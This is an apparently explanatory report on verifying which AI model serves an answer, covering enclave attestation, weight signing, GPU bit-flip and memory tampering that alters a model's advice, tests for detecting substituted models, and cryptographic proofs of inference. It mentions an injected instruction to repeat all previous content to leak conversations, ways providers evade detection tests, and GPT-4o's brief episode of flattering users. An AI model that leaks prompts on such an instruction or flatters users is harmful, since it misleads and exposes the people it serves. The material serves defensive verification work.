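| System prompt (instructions that the service adds to each request) | Make the model leave out or repeat parts of a record | Measure the text and publish it in a log |
| Tool list (programs the model may call) | Let the model send parts of a record to an outside service | Measure the list and block all other connections |
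| Routing | Forward the record to a server that nobody has attested | Encrypt the record so that only the attested server can read it |
| Debug mode | Let the operator watch the program at work | Refuse the server if debugging is on |

Logging a system prompt is practical. NCC Group's (2025) review of WhatsApp's service covered transparency proofs for the model's prompts as well as for the software images.

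Encryption fixes the routing problem only if it covers every security-critical part of the request. Venice, a company that resells private inference, sends each request with a key that the server uses to encrypt the answer. Miller reports that this key travels outside the encrypted part of the request, and that Venice's own server rewrites it every time. An insider could therefore substitute another key and read the answer. The security researcher KTibow, who found the flaw, also warned that Venice or Phala could insert an instruction to repeat all previous content, so that the answer would include the whole conversation. Four volunteer reviews, including Miller's own, had missed the flaw since March. The user's software could prevent the substitution by putting the key inside the encrypted part of the request.

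Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if a TEE can decrypt the weights with debugging on, an attacker can probably decrypt them outside the TEE as well. An AMD report shows whether hardware debugging is on, but the verifier can detect a developer's bypass switch in the serving software only if something measures that setting. Phala, which runs all its models in TEEs, was apparently one of the three providers that OpenRouter removed. According to Miller, the breached Phala server was running in a developer bypass mode, and the attacker got in through the company's monitoring dashboard. An open-source developer had already reported similar problems with Phala's production traffic.

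## Checking that the right model is loaded and served

Suppose the hospital's server passes attestation, and its code and settings are sound. The server can still load the wrong weights, because the launch digest usually doesn't cover them. The hospital has four things to establish about the model:

1. The file on disk is the one the vendor published.
2. The weights in GPU memory are the ones in that file.
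3. That model produced the answers the hospital receives.
4. That model is the one someone evaluated.

### Signing the file

A vendor signs a model much as it signs a program, by hashing the weights and signing the hash. The main difficulty is that large models take a long time to hash. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) estimates that a CPU can take several minutes to hash a 100-gigabyte model, and some models exceed a terabyte.

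Large models usually come as many separate files, called shards. The vendor can hash each shard and sign the list of hashes, or combine the hashes in pairs until only one is left. The second structure is called a Merkle tree. For four shards with hashes h1 to h4:

left = hash(h1, h2)

right = hash(h3, h4)

root = hash(left, right)

The vendor signs the root, which changes if anyone alters any shard. If an update affects only shard 3, the vendor recalculates only h3, "right" and the root. To check shard 3 without the other shards, a server needs only that shard, h4, "left" and the signed root. With 1,024 shards, it would need ten hashes besides the signed root, instead of the hashes of all 1,023 other shards.

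A signature covers exact bytes, but models often change after their developer releases them. Operators commonly quantise a model, storing its weights less precisely to save memory. The quantised file has a different hash, so the developer's signature no longer applies and whoever quantised the model has to sign the new version. Operators may also add an adapter, a small file of extra numbers that adjusts a model for a particular task. The original weights still match their signature, but the combination may behave quite differently. The hospital's verifier should therefore require approved hashes for both the weights and the adapter.

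An old version with a known defect also keeps its valid signature, so the hospital should accept only one particular root hash, not everything the vendor has ever signed. As with LiteLLM's malicious release, the signature would be just as valid on a poisoned model.

The check also has to run somewhere trustworthy. Spoczynski and Melara note that the industry specification, OpenSSF Model Signing, relies on verification by software. A compromised host could skip the verification and report success, so the measured image on the hospital's server should include the verification code.

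### Weights that change after the check

Normally the CPU hashes the weights, and then the GPU uses them. An attacker who controls the host can alter the weights between these two steps, which is called a time-of-check-to-time-of-use attack. This is especially easy if the software hashes the file on disk and then reads it again to load the model, because the attacker can swap the file between the two reads.

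Spoczynski and Melara of Intel Labs propose hashing the weights on the GPU. This removes the gap and should also be faster, since they put typical memory speeds at 100 gigabytes per second for a CPU and a terabyte or more for a GPU. They expect signing to take seconds instead of minutes. They also claim less than a millisecond per gigabyte, which looks optimistic because, at a terabyte per second, reading alone takes a millisecond per gigabyte.

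Only part of the proposal works on current hardware. GPUs can already calculate the hashes, but the hardware attestation that would make the result tamper-proof depends on Intel's TDX Connect, which gives an attested GPU direct access to a VM's private memory. Until that attestation is available, an attacker who controls the GPU's driver could tamper with the weights and falsify their hash.

A server with a confidential GPU can close most of the gap without new hardware. The measured software copies the weights into the VM's private memory, hashes that copy, and sends the same copy to the GPU over the encrypted channel, so the host can't change the weights between the check and the transfer.

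The weights can also change once they are in GPU memory. In 2025 the University of Toronto group that later built GPUBreach demonstrated GPUHammer, which uses Rowhammer to corrupt a model. According to the University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability*, the attack flips a single bit in the exponent of one weight, the part that sets the number's scale. In a common 16-bit format, flipping the highest exponent bit of a weight of 0.5 turns it into 32,768, which can dominate the calculations that depend on it. Tom's Hardware's *New Rowhammer attack silently corrupts AI models on GDDR6 Nvidia cards* reports that one flip could cut a model's accuracy from 80% to under 1%.

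The researchers used an RTX A6000, the same workstation card as GPUBreach, so the result may not carry over to the hospital's H100 or B200. Hospital staff would also soon notice a model that was wrong 99% of the time. A small, deliberate change to the weights is more dangerous because the summaries would still look normal.

The security firm Eclypsium demonstrated such changes with NVIDIA in October 2026. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes a compromise that affects a model's reasoning and that traditional security controls don't detect. *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) reports two cases in which the researchers altered the weights. In one, they remotely raised a model's estimate of the probability that China would invade Taiwan. In the other, a model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate care. The attack takes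 less than a minute, and users see no sign of it.

Eclypsium's report, as quoted by International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026), describes an "integrity gap" between the file that was loaded and the memory used to produce answers. Once loaded, weights, adapters and system prompts are ordinary data, and any component with enough privileges can change them after verification. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) lists software, firmware, memory controllers, management processors and attached devices as components that could do this. The easiest target is the host, including its operating system and graphics drivers. An attacker could also make subtler changes than those in the two demonstrations, such as biasing a coding model towards weaker security checks.

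According to 何, NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory protections block this route. That answer is reasonable for the hospital's server if confidential mode is on, because the host should then be unable to write to the GPU's memory. Without that protection, a server could pass every signature check and still give the chest-pain advice. Rehashing the weights at intervals would help, but an attacker could change the weights and restore them between two checks.

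### Testing a service from its answers

Many customers use a model over the internet without any attestation. If the hospital bought its summaries from a reseller, it would see only the text that came back.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied how well a customer in this position can detect a substituted model in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*. A provider can save money by running a smaller model than the one it advertises, or a quantised version of it. It might also redirect requests when the advertised model is busy.

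Asking the model what it is doesn't help much. Cai and colleagues asked several models 500 times each, and the answers revealed at most the model's family and developer. Fewer than 5% of direct questions about size or precision got a correct answer. A system prompt telling a non-Llama model that it was Llama often made it give the wrong name.

Software that recognises a model's writing style does better, but only when the models differ enough. In earlier work, classifiers told different models apart with about 98% accuracy, and larger and smaller models of the same series with about 80%. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish original models from quantised ones, using 10,000 samples from each version. Accuracy stayed between 48% and 52%, where guessing would give 50%.

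*Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats the problem as a statistical comparison. A model usually gives varied answers to the same prompt, so the customer collects many answers from the provider and many from a trusted copy of the model. The test measures how similar two answers are by counting the positions where they have the same token. It then calculates a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

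MMD² = average similarity within set A + average similarity within set B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

Suppose every answer is one word, and the genuine model answers "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30%. A substitute model gives each answer half the time. Two answers from the genuine model match with probability 0.58, two from the substitute match with probability 0.50, and an answer from one model matches an answer from the other with probability 0.50. The squared distance is 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08. If both sets of answers came from the same model, it would be zero apart from chance variation.

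To allow for chance, the test repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two sets and recalculates the distance each time. If the real distance is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, the customer concludes that the models differ.

*Model Equality Testing* found this measure effective against quantisation, fine-tuning and watermarking (hidden statistical marks in the text). Cai and colleagues had less success. They used 25 prompts, answers of up to 50 tokens and 1,000 shuffles, and ran each comparison 100 times. On smaller models, the test detected quantisation in fewer than 20% of runs and usually in about 5%, which is no better than the false-alarm rate they had set. More samples would help, but the customer has to send a query for each one.

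A provider can make detection harder by using the substitute model for only some requests. In the yes-or-no example, a provider that does this for a fifth of requests answers "yes" 66% of the time. The squared distance falls from 0.08 to 0.0032, one twenty-fifth of its value under full substitution. Cai and colleagues found that the test's detection rate on the larger models, which it handled better at first, dropped when the substituted share was down to 20%.

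*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a test in which the customer scores each answer by how highly the genuine model would have ranked its tokens, then sees where that score falls among the scores of the genuine model's own answers. If the provider is honest, the score is equally likely to land at any position among them. If too many scores land near one end, the provider is probably running something else. The test outperformed existing methods at detecting several kinds of substitution, and its queries are meant to be hard to tell from ordinary use. But the customer has to run a genuine copy of the model, which limits the test to models with public weights. The hospital can't use it because its vendor keeps the weights secret.

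### False accusations and evasive providers

These tests can also wrongly flag an honest provider. Two companies may serve the same weights with different system prompts or temperatures (temperature controls how random the answers are), so their answers differ even though the model is the same. Three tests from 2026 are designed to distinguish such differences from substitution.

*API-TAIL* (2026) distinguishes a changed setting, which shifts all the answers, from partial substitution, which adds a few that don't fit. The test finds the temperature at which the whole batch best fits the claimed model, then counts the answers that are still very improbable. It flags the provider if there are more of these than honest providers' configurations produce. With few queries, it detected low rates of substitution better than adapted versions of the MMD and rank tests.

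*AgentProv* (2026) records which tool the model calls in a set of test situations, rather than the wording of its responses. Small changes to the prompt rarely alter which tool it calls. The test distinguished the models in all 630 pairs it compared, but it works only for models that use tools.

*KBF* (2026) checks which facts a model can recall at the edge of its knowledge. It compares a reseller's service with the developer's official one, so the customer doesn't need the weights. The hospital could use it if the vendor offered an official service. Across 16 commercial services, it detected all 155 financially worthwhile substitutions and wrongly flagged none of the 16 honest controls. But 16 controls are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a test that wrongly flagged one honest provider in ten would still clear all 16 nearly one time in five.

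A provider that recognises a test can defeat it by sending the test prompts to the genuine model and everything else to the cheap one. Cai and colleagues point out that a provider can easily recognise fixed benchmark questions by matching their text. The rank-based test is harder to spot, but its developers did not try it against a provider that knows how it works and reroutes the prompts most likely to give it away. The hospital can make its tests harder to recognise by mixing the prompts into its normal traffic and changing them often.

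Providers could help customers check which model they are using by returning more than text. Some services return log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each token. Cai and colleagues found these more reliable than text alone, but four of the 11 providers they listed in March 2025, including Anthropic and Amazon's Bedrock, did not offer them. A provider trying to avoid detection could also get the log probabilities from the genuine model whenever it suspected a test. Replaying the computation with the same random seed, or checking fingerprints of the model's internal activations, gives stronger evidence of which model produced an individual answer.

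For now, a test based on the model's answers can give a useful warning, especially against a careless or greedy reseller, but passing it doesn't prove which model is running. Where the hospital can get attestation that covers the weights, it should rely on that instead.

### When the same name means different systems

Honest providers also change their systems without renaming them. In April 2025, users noticed that OpenAI's GPT-4o had become unusually flattering. OpenAI traced this to a training update and reversed it within four days, but the model was called GPT-4o throughout, so a researcher who had tested it the week before could not tell whether the results still applied.

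*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) defines this problem formally. An identifier, such as a model name, is stable over a context if it always leads to the same configuration there. The context might be a period of time, a region or a group of users. The configuration includes the weights, system prompts, safety filters, settings, serving software and hardware. A safety claim is "bound" if its identifier is stable in every context where people want to rely on the claim. An unbound claim may be true of the tested system, but nobody can tell whether they are using that system.

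They tested the most detailed identifier they could find, the "system_fingerprint" field that OpenAI returned with each answer to indicate the configuration that produced it. Between March 11 and May 10, 2026, they collected 69,600 fingerprints, 11,600 for each of six model names, using the same prompt, account and settings throughout.

| Model name | Different fingerprints | Share of the most common one |
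|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, dated May 13, 2024 | 37 | 18.8% |
| GPT-4o, dated November 20, 2024 | 77 | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o, dated August 6, 2024 | 129 | 10.2% |
| GPT-4o, no date | 137 | 10.4% |
| GPT-4.1, dated April 14, 2025 | 163 | 8.4% |
| GPT-4.1, no date | 223 | 7.2% |

Model names with a date are supposed to refer to a fixed version, yet even the most stable of them returned 37 fingerprints. The fingerprint may also change with the hardware or serving software, and OpenAI doesn't publish exactly what it covers, so this doesn't show that OpenAI changed the weights. Either way, a customer can't use the fingerprint to confirm that today's system is the one an auditor tested in March. OpenAI has marked the field as deprecated and left it out of its newer interface.

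The same problem affects pre-release audits. An auditor may test a model through a private connection, and the provider may then release a version with different filters under the same name. The auditor can't tell from the name whether the approval still applies.

Ristea and Mavroudis consider two remedies, behavioural testing and attestation. Outsiders can regularly test a service's behaviour without the provider's cooperation, which should eventually reveal ordinary changes. But a provider that knows the test questions can tune a new version to give the old answers. With attestation, any change to the measured configuration produces a different report, even if the answers stay the same. NVIDIA published its reference architecture for key release in May 2026, so their objection that attestation needs key management that doesn't yet exist for AI is out of date. Their other objection, that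 the provider has to agree to attestation, still holds.

### Tying an evaluation to the weights

Even if the hospital knows the hash of the model it is using, it still needs to know that a published test result belongs to that hash. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, run the test itself inside a TEE. The procedure also works when the vendor won't show the auditor its weights and the auditor won't show the vendor its questions:

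1. The vendor and the auditor check the TEE's attestation. The vendor then sends its encrypted weights, and the auditor sends its encrypted test code and questions.
2. The TEE hashes everything it receives and runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither the model nor the test code can interfere with the measurements.
3. The TEE signs a statement that binds the hashes of the model, test code and questions to the result, and publishes it in a transparency log.
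4. When the hospital later uses the model, a TEE retrieves that statement and hashes the weights that the vendor loads. It stops if the hashes differ.
5. With each answer, the TEE returns a signed statement that links the model, the prompt, the answer and the test result.

Keeping the questions secret also prevents the vendor from training the model on them.

The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU. Schnabl and colleagues therefore used a small model, Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights, quantised to four bits, and gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks.

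| Set-up | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 CPU cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| No enclave, 4 CPU cores | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| No enclave, 8 CPU cores | 3.54 | $3.01 |
| No enclave, GPU | 202 | $0.12 |

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much per token as the same number of CPU cores without one. By Schnabl and colleagues' prices, it cost about 48 times as much as a GPU. The 21.7-fold difference they report is between the unprotected CPU and the GPU. At the enclave's speed, a 500-token patient summary would take about four and a half minutes.

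Most of this overhead comes from running a language model on a CPU. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version with confidential GPUs to reduce it to about five times. Asad and Grunseid's later measurements on the B200 suggest that it could now be far lower.

An audit is weaker evidence if the vendor runs it on a smaller, quantised version of the model and serves the full one. The protocol allows the vendor to present such an audit as an approximation, with a TEE certifying that it made the quantised model from the original. But the two versions can behave differently. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the quantised model in the enclave scored 51.4% and the more precise version on the GPU scored 58.9%, although Schnabl and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the amount of text each could handle. The hospital should ask for an audit of the exact version it will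 use, with the same system prompt and filters.

The test also needs to be relevant to the model's intended use. A signed MMLU score doesn't show whether a model summarises medical records accurately. A correctly identified model may also have hidden bad behaviour that the test never triggers.

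## Verifying an answer by replaying or proving the computation

With a matching hash and a signed audit, the hospital knows which weights the server loaded and how they scored. It still needs evidence that those weights produced the summary on its screen, particularly if someone may have forged the attestation. Tests that use only the model's answers need many samples and can't show whether those weights produced one particular answer. Inference verification uses more information. Either someone repeats the computation, or the provider supplies a proof of it.

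### Why a second run gives a different answer

The obvious check, running the model again on the same input and comparing the answers, often fails even when everyone is honest. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which one model answered the same prompt 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers, although it always picked the token it calculated to be most probable.

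The main cause is rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the order of a sum affects the result. With three significant digits:

(1,000 + 4) + 4 = 1,000

1,000 + (4 + 4) = 1,010

In the first line, each addition gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000. A GPU splits long sums into parts, and the order in which it adds them depends on the type of chip, the software version and how many requests it is processing together. The hospital's summary can therefore depend slightly on how busy the server was.

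Mixture-of-experts models have another source of variation. They send each token to a few of their many sub-networks, called experts, and an expert may be able to process only a limited number of tokens at a time. Which expert handles a word from the patient's record can therefore depend on what other customers sent in the same batch.

The numerical differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two have almost equal scores. The model then continues from a different text.

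On fixed hardware, GPU code that always adds in the same order can remove much of this variation, and a replay then only has to check that the results are identical. But many providers mix GPU types and write their own serving software, so Karvonen and colleagues designed a check that tolerates harmless differences.

### Why checking is cheaper than generating

A model generates an answer one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. A verifier already has the whole answer, so it can run the prompt and answer through the model in one pass, calculating the model's scores for every position in parallel. Karvonen and colleagues put this at three to five times the speed of generating the answer.

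Reading also prevents a harmless difference early in a summary from spoiling the check of everything after it, because the verifier's copy of the model predicts each token from the provider's preceding text, not its own.

### Token-DiFR

For each possible next token i, a model calculates a raw score called a logit. Many serving programs, including the widely used vLLM, then add random noise g, scaled by the temperature T, and choose the token with the highest total:

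z_i = logit_i + T × g_i

The noise follows the Gumbel distribution, so each token is chosen with exactly the probability the model assigns it. This random-looking noise comes from a generator that always produces the same numbers from the same starting value, or seed. If the provider and the verifier use the same seed, they add the same noise, and only small numerical differences can make an honest provider's choices differ from the verifier's. In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly.

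Token-DiFR measures how far the provider's claimed token falls short of the verifier's own choice:

gap = z of the verifier's token − z of the claimed token

Suppose there are three possible tokens and the temperature is 1.

| Token | Logit | Noise | z | Gap if the provider claims this token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 1.9 | 0.3 | 2.2 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 1.9 |

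The verifier would choose B. If the provider claims A, rounding is a plausible explanation because A's total is so close to B's, but it is a poor explanation if the provider claims C.

Services usually rule out very improbable tokens before they sample. If the provider claims a token that the verifier's copy has ruled out, the gap is infinite, so Token-DiFR caps it to stop one outlier from dominating the average. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and flags the provider if the result exceeds a threshold taken from honest runs.

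The customer or the verifier should choose the seed. Otherwise, the provider could generate answers with a hundred different seeds and send the one it prefers, and every gap would still be close to zero.

At temperature zero the noise disappears from the formula, so the check needs no shared seed and, as the ICML 2026 version of *DiFR* notes, no cooperation from the provider. Karvonen and colleagues tried this on five public services running Llama 3.1 8B, with 2,000 prompts and about half a million tokens for each service. Groq's answers were close to those of the full-precision model. SiliconFlow's resembled those of an 8-bit version, which is what it advertised. The other three differed more, but two of them used an older template for formatting conversations, which probably explains much of the difference. A dishonest provider could pass the check by running the right model only for temperature-zero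 requests.

### How many tokens the check needs

Karvonen and colleagues found that a model with a small misconfiguration still picks the same token as a correctly configured one more than 95% of the time, so evidence of the problem builds up slowly. The table gives their results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of their three models, with honest runs from two types of GPU pooled. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation of honest from altered output. The scores count only thresholds that wrongly flag fewer than 1% of honest batches.

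| Change by the provider | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Weights stored in 4 bits | 0.792 | 0.977 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Key-value cache stored in 8 bits | 0.537 | 0.587 | 0.718 | 0.930 | 1.000 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.499 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.498 |

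Karvonen and colleagues' headline figure for 4-bit weights is higher than the stricter score, above 0.999 within 300 tokens, because it also counts thresholds that raise many false alarms. A verifier that might accuse a supplier of fraud should use the stricter score.

Token-DiFR did not detect the change in temperature even at 10,000 tokens. A simpler measure, the average probability that the model assigns to the provider's tokens, did. But a provider can easily defeat the simpler measure by serving a 4-bit model and adjusting its temperature until the average looks right. In a test of this trick on Llama 3.1 8B, the simpler measure's accuracy fell to near chance, while Token-DiFR still detected the substitution. The verifier can calculate both measures from the same replay with little extra computation.

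When the verifier used the same type of GPU and the same software as the provider, Token-DiFR detected every change in the table within a few thousand tokens. On the two smaller models, mixing hardware had almost no effect. Someone also has to decide which differences are harmless. Karvonen and colleagues excluded one honest set-up of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which ran on different serving software, from their baseline because its differences were about as large as those from an 8-bit cache.

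An average can also miss a single changed word, such as the name of a drug. Whether that word stands out depends on the hardware the provider and verifier use. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, about one honest token in 1,000 had a gap above 4 when the provider used an A100 and the verifier an H200. If such gaps are spread evenly, roughly two in five honest 500-token summaries contain at least one, so a large gap is weak evidence of tampering. When both used an H200 in the same configuration, 999 in 1,000 tokens had a gap of 0.01 or less, so a swapped drug name would usually stand out.

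To replay an answer, the verifier needs the model's weights and the prompt. The hospital doesn't have the weights, but its vendor does. The vendor also has a reason to replay the operator's answers, since an intruder might hide stolen weights in them. But to replay a real summary, the vendor would have to read the patient's record. To avoid this, the vendor could run the replay inside an attested TEE, or the hospital could mix made-up records into its traffic and let the vendor check only the summaries of those.

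### Fingerprints of the model's internal state

Comparing tokens is a coarse check because a model that differs slightly from the expected one usually produces the same token, even though its activations (the numbers computed inside the model) differ. A provider can therefore record a small fingerprint of the activations with each answer, and a verifier with the same weights can recompute the activations and check them against the fingerprint.

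*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) builds the fingerprint from the largest activations in the last layer. The fingerprint takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, about a thousandth of the space needed to store the layer's output for Llama 3.1 8B. In the paper's tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or precision and raised no false alarms, even across different GPU types. Karvonen and colleagues object that TOPLOC applies one threshold to all models and that this threshold misses small changes such as quantisation.

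Activation-DiFR, an alternative to Token-DiFR, multiplies the list of activations by a random matrix that the server and the verifier each generate from a shared seed. This can shorten the list from at least 4,096 numbers in current models to only eight. Random projections roughly preserve distances, so if the two short lists are far apart, the full lists probably were too. On Qwen3-30B-A3B with mixed hardware, Activation-DiFR separated 4-bit weights perfectly after four tokens, while Token-DiFR needed about 1,000. It also needed 25–75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy.

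A fingerprint shows only that the model was run on the text, not that the model generated it. An attacker on the hospital's server could write a summary with a false statement about a drug, run the genuine model over it, record the activations and send a valid fingerprint. Token-DiFR is a better defence here because the model would not have generated those words with the agreed seed.

Fingerprints still work well against a provider that wants to save money, because it has to run the right model to produce the right activations, and that costs as much as serving honestly. Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both checks for critical applications.

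### Exact replay, with a deposit at stake

A statistical check leaves room for argument about thresholds. EigenAI, a service built on the Ethereum blockchain, avoids this by making the model's output exactly repeatable. Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026), in *EigenAI*, fix everything that could change a result, including the GPU type, the driver version and the order of sums. Two honest runs then give identical bytes. The procedure is as follows:

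1. The customer signs a request that specifies the model, software image, GPU type, driver, sampling rules and seed.
2. The operator runs it, encrypts the request and the answer, and publishes them with a signed receipt that contains their hashes.
3. During a fixed period, anyone can challenge the result.
4. After a challenge, the system picks a committee of verifiers, weighted by how much money each has deposited. Each verifier decrypts the request inside a TEE, reruns it and votes on whether the bytes match.
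5. If at least two-thirds find a match, the answer stands. Otherwise the operator loses part of its deposit and the committee's majority answer replaces the original.

Replay happens only on request, so the system normally uses about as much computation as ordinary inference. A few randomly chosen verifiers can also run an audit that takes less computation and carries no penalty.

Alves and colleagues argue that a single honest rerun is enough to detect fraud, but punishing it relies on the design's assumption that verifiers holding at least two-thirds of the deposits are honest. If a little over a third of a committee votes falsely, an honest operator loses its money. The penalty also deters only operators that stand to gain less from fraud than their deposit.

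For a hospital, privacy is the bigger worry. The encrypted patient records would sit in durable shared storage, and an attacker with a forged attestation report might obtain the decryption key. EigenAI is better suited to its intended uses, such as settling bets in prediction markets, than to medical records.

### Checking blocks of a secret model

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case where the customer never sees the weights. Its system, AFTUNE, checks both answers and fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a customer's own data. If the hospital paid to fine-tune the vendor's model on its discharge letters, it would want evidence that the provider used those letters and no others.

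AFTUNE divides the work into blocks, for example four of the model's layers over three training steps. The provider works at full speed on ordinary GPUs, but at the edges of each block it stores the intermediate values and sends their hashes to the customer. Later the customer picks some blocks to check. For each one, a TEE on the provider's side loads the stored values, checks them against the hashes, recomputes the block and compares the results. The customer learns only whether each block passed, so the weights stay secret.

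Each block starts with the values that the previous block ended with. A provider that cheats therefore has to compute at least one block incorrectly, and the customer can detect this by recomputing that block. The provider mustn't know in advance which blocks the customer will pick, or it would compute those honestly and cheat in the rest.

AFTUNE allows for small rounding differences, so a change smaller than the tolerance would pass. It also protects only the correctness of the work, because the main computation runs outside the TEE, where the hospital's letters are readable on the provider's machines. Jin and colleagues chose this design partly because they considered it impractical to run a whole large model inside a TEE. That reason is now weaker, at least for generating answers, because Asad and Grunseid ran a 229-billion-weight model on protected GPUs with a small loss of speed. AFTUNE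 remains useful where the accelerators have no TEE.

### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof of inference lets anyone check an answer without the weights or a TEE, whereas all the methods above rely on one or the other. The provider publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that binds the provider to one exact set of weights. With each answer, it sends a proof that the committed weights produced that answer. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing about the weights.

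In outline, such a proof works like this:

1. The provider replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers and fixed rounding rules, so that each input has exactly one correct result.
2. It runs this version and commits to every intermediate value.
3. It expresses the rules that link these values as equations between polynomials. One rule might be that a layer's output equals its inputs multiplied by its weights.
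4. The verifier picks random points, and the provider has to give the polynomials' values there and show that they fit the commitment. In practice a hash of the provider's earlier messages supplies the random points, so no verifier needs to be present.

Checking a few random points is enough because two different polynomials of degree d in one variable agree at most at d points. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) draws points from a set of about 2^124 values, so a false polynomial has almost no chance of giving the right value at a random point.

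Sable calculates with remainders after division by a prime number just below 2^31, which is fast on a GPU. But different numbers can leave the same remainder, as 1 and 8 do after division by 7, so a cheating provider could pass off a false result as the correct one. Solberg therefore proves limits on the size of every intermediate value.

Until recently these proofs were far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues give figures for two earlier systems, zkLLM (2024) and one by Chen and colleagues (2025). Two systems from November 2026, Sable and FlashProve, are much faster. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve as a way for a provider to commit to a model and prove that each response came from that model. The FlashProve time in the table is from Razzaq's *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (2026).

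| System | Model | Proving time |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion weights | 803 seconds per pass through the model, plus 986 to commit |
| Chen and colleagues (2025) | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 2,646 seconds per token |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | 221–226 seconds for 24 requests of 1,024 tokens |

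The models and hardware differ, so the rows aren't directly comparable. By Solberg's own comparison, Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per weight and token. FlashProve benefits from Maverick's design, which uses only about 17 billion of its weights for each token. FlashProve is also much faster when it proves requests together. Razzaq reports 111 tokens per second in batches of 24 and 17 for a single request.

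Proving an answer is still far more expensive than computing it. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove tokens as to compute them, and proving a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts FlashProve's overhead at about 72 times the GPU cost of ordinary serving, and 94 times at the heaviest load. Checking a proof is manageable, since a FlashProve proof is about 19 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check on an ordinary processor. Sable's is about 135 megabytes and takes 19 seconds.

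### What the new proofs leave out

FlashProve hides the weights, as the hospital's vendor would insist. But Solberg, whose system competes with it, points out that by default a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the most probable continuation of the text before it. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply by a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling at all, and it accepts a reply that someone has cut short, so a summary missing its final paragraph on allergies would still verify.

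Sable's proofs cover every token, the random sampling and where the answer stops. Each proof reveals a little about the model's weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model, so Sable is suitable only for models with public weights.

Both systems prove the computation of a whole-number version of the model, whose outputs sometimes differ from the original's. For Qwen2.5-32B, Sable's version matched the original's most probable next token at 86.3% of positions in a standard set of Wikipedia text. FlashProve's version of Maverick disagreed with the 16-bit model at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions in two sets. Scores on whole tasks drop less. On two Qwen3 models, Sable stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the original on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic. The proof applies only if the provider serves the whole-number version, so the hospital would need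 its medical audit repeated on that version.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), an independent researcher's project, aims to remove this restriction by proving answers from ordinary, unmodified serving software, including answers generated with random sampling. One proof for a model with 0.6 billion weights currently takes 450 seconds of GPU time, and part of the argument that the proof hides the weights is unfinished.

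The software that produces and checks a proof can also be wrong. The FlashProve team proved its protocol sound in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, and wrote a slow reference verifier in the same language. According to Pogorelec, the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match, and someone has to compare them by hand. An error in the prover matters less than one in the verifier, because a sound verifier rejects a bad proof whatever produced it.

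Proving only part of the computation is much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) has the provider commit to all the intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveal only those along one path through the network. zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove the entire computation on Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. However, checking one path doesn't directly verify the values off it. The proof also contains the weights along the path, which a vendor with a secret model may not accept.

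### How many answers to check

Nobody has to check every answer. If the verifier picks each answer for checking with probability p, and the provider has altered n answers, the probability of picking at least one altered answer is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 1% and 300 altered answers, this is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. It falls to about 50% with 69 altered answers and to 1% with one.

Random checks are therefore likely to catch a provider that cheats routinely, but likely to miss an attacker who changes only one patient's summary. The hospital could also always check certain answers, such as those that recommend a change of medication.

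The formula assumes that the check detects every altered answer it examines. If it detects only half of them, the chance of catching at least one of the 300 falls from 95% to about 78%. The check can also flag unaltered answers. If a hospital replays 1,000 of its 100,000 summaries and the false-alarm rate is 1%, about ten unaltered summaries will be flagged. One flagged answer is therefore a reason to replay more, and a single mismatch could be decisive only with an exact method such as EigenAI's.

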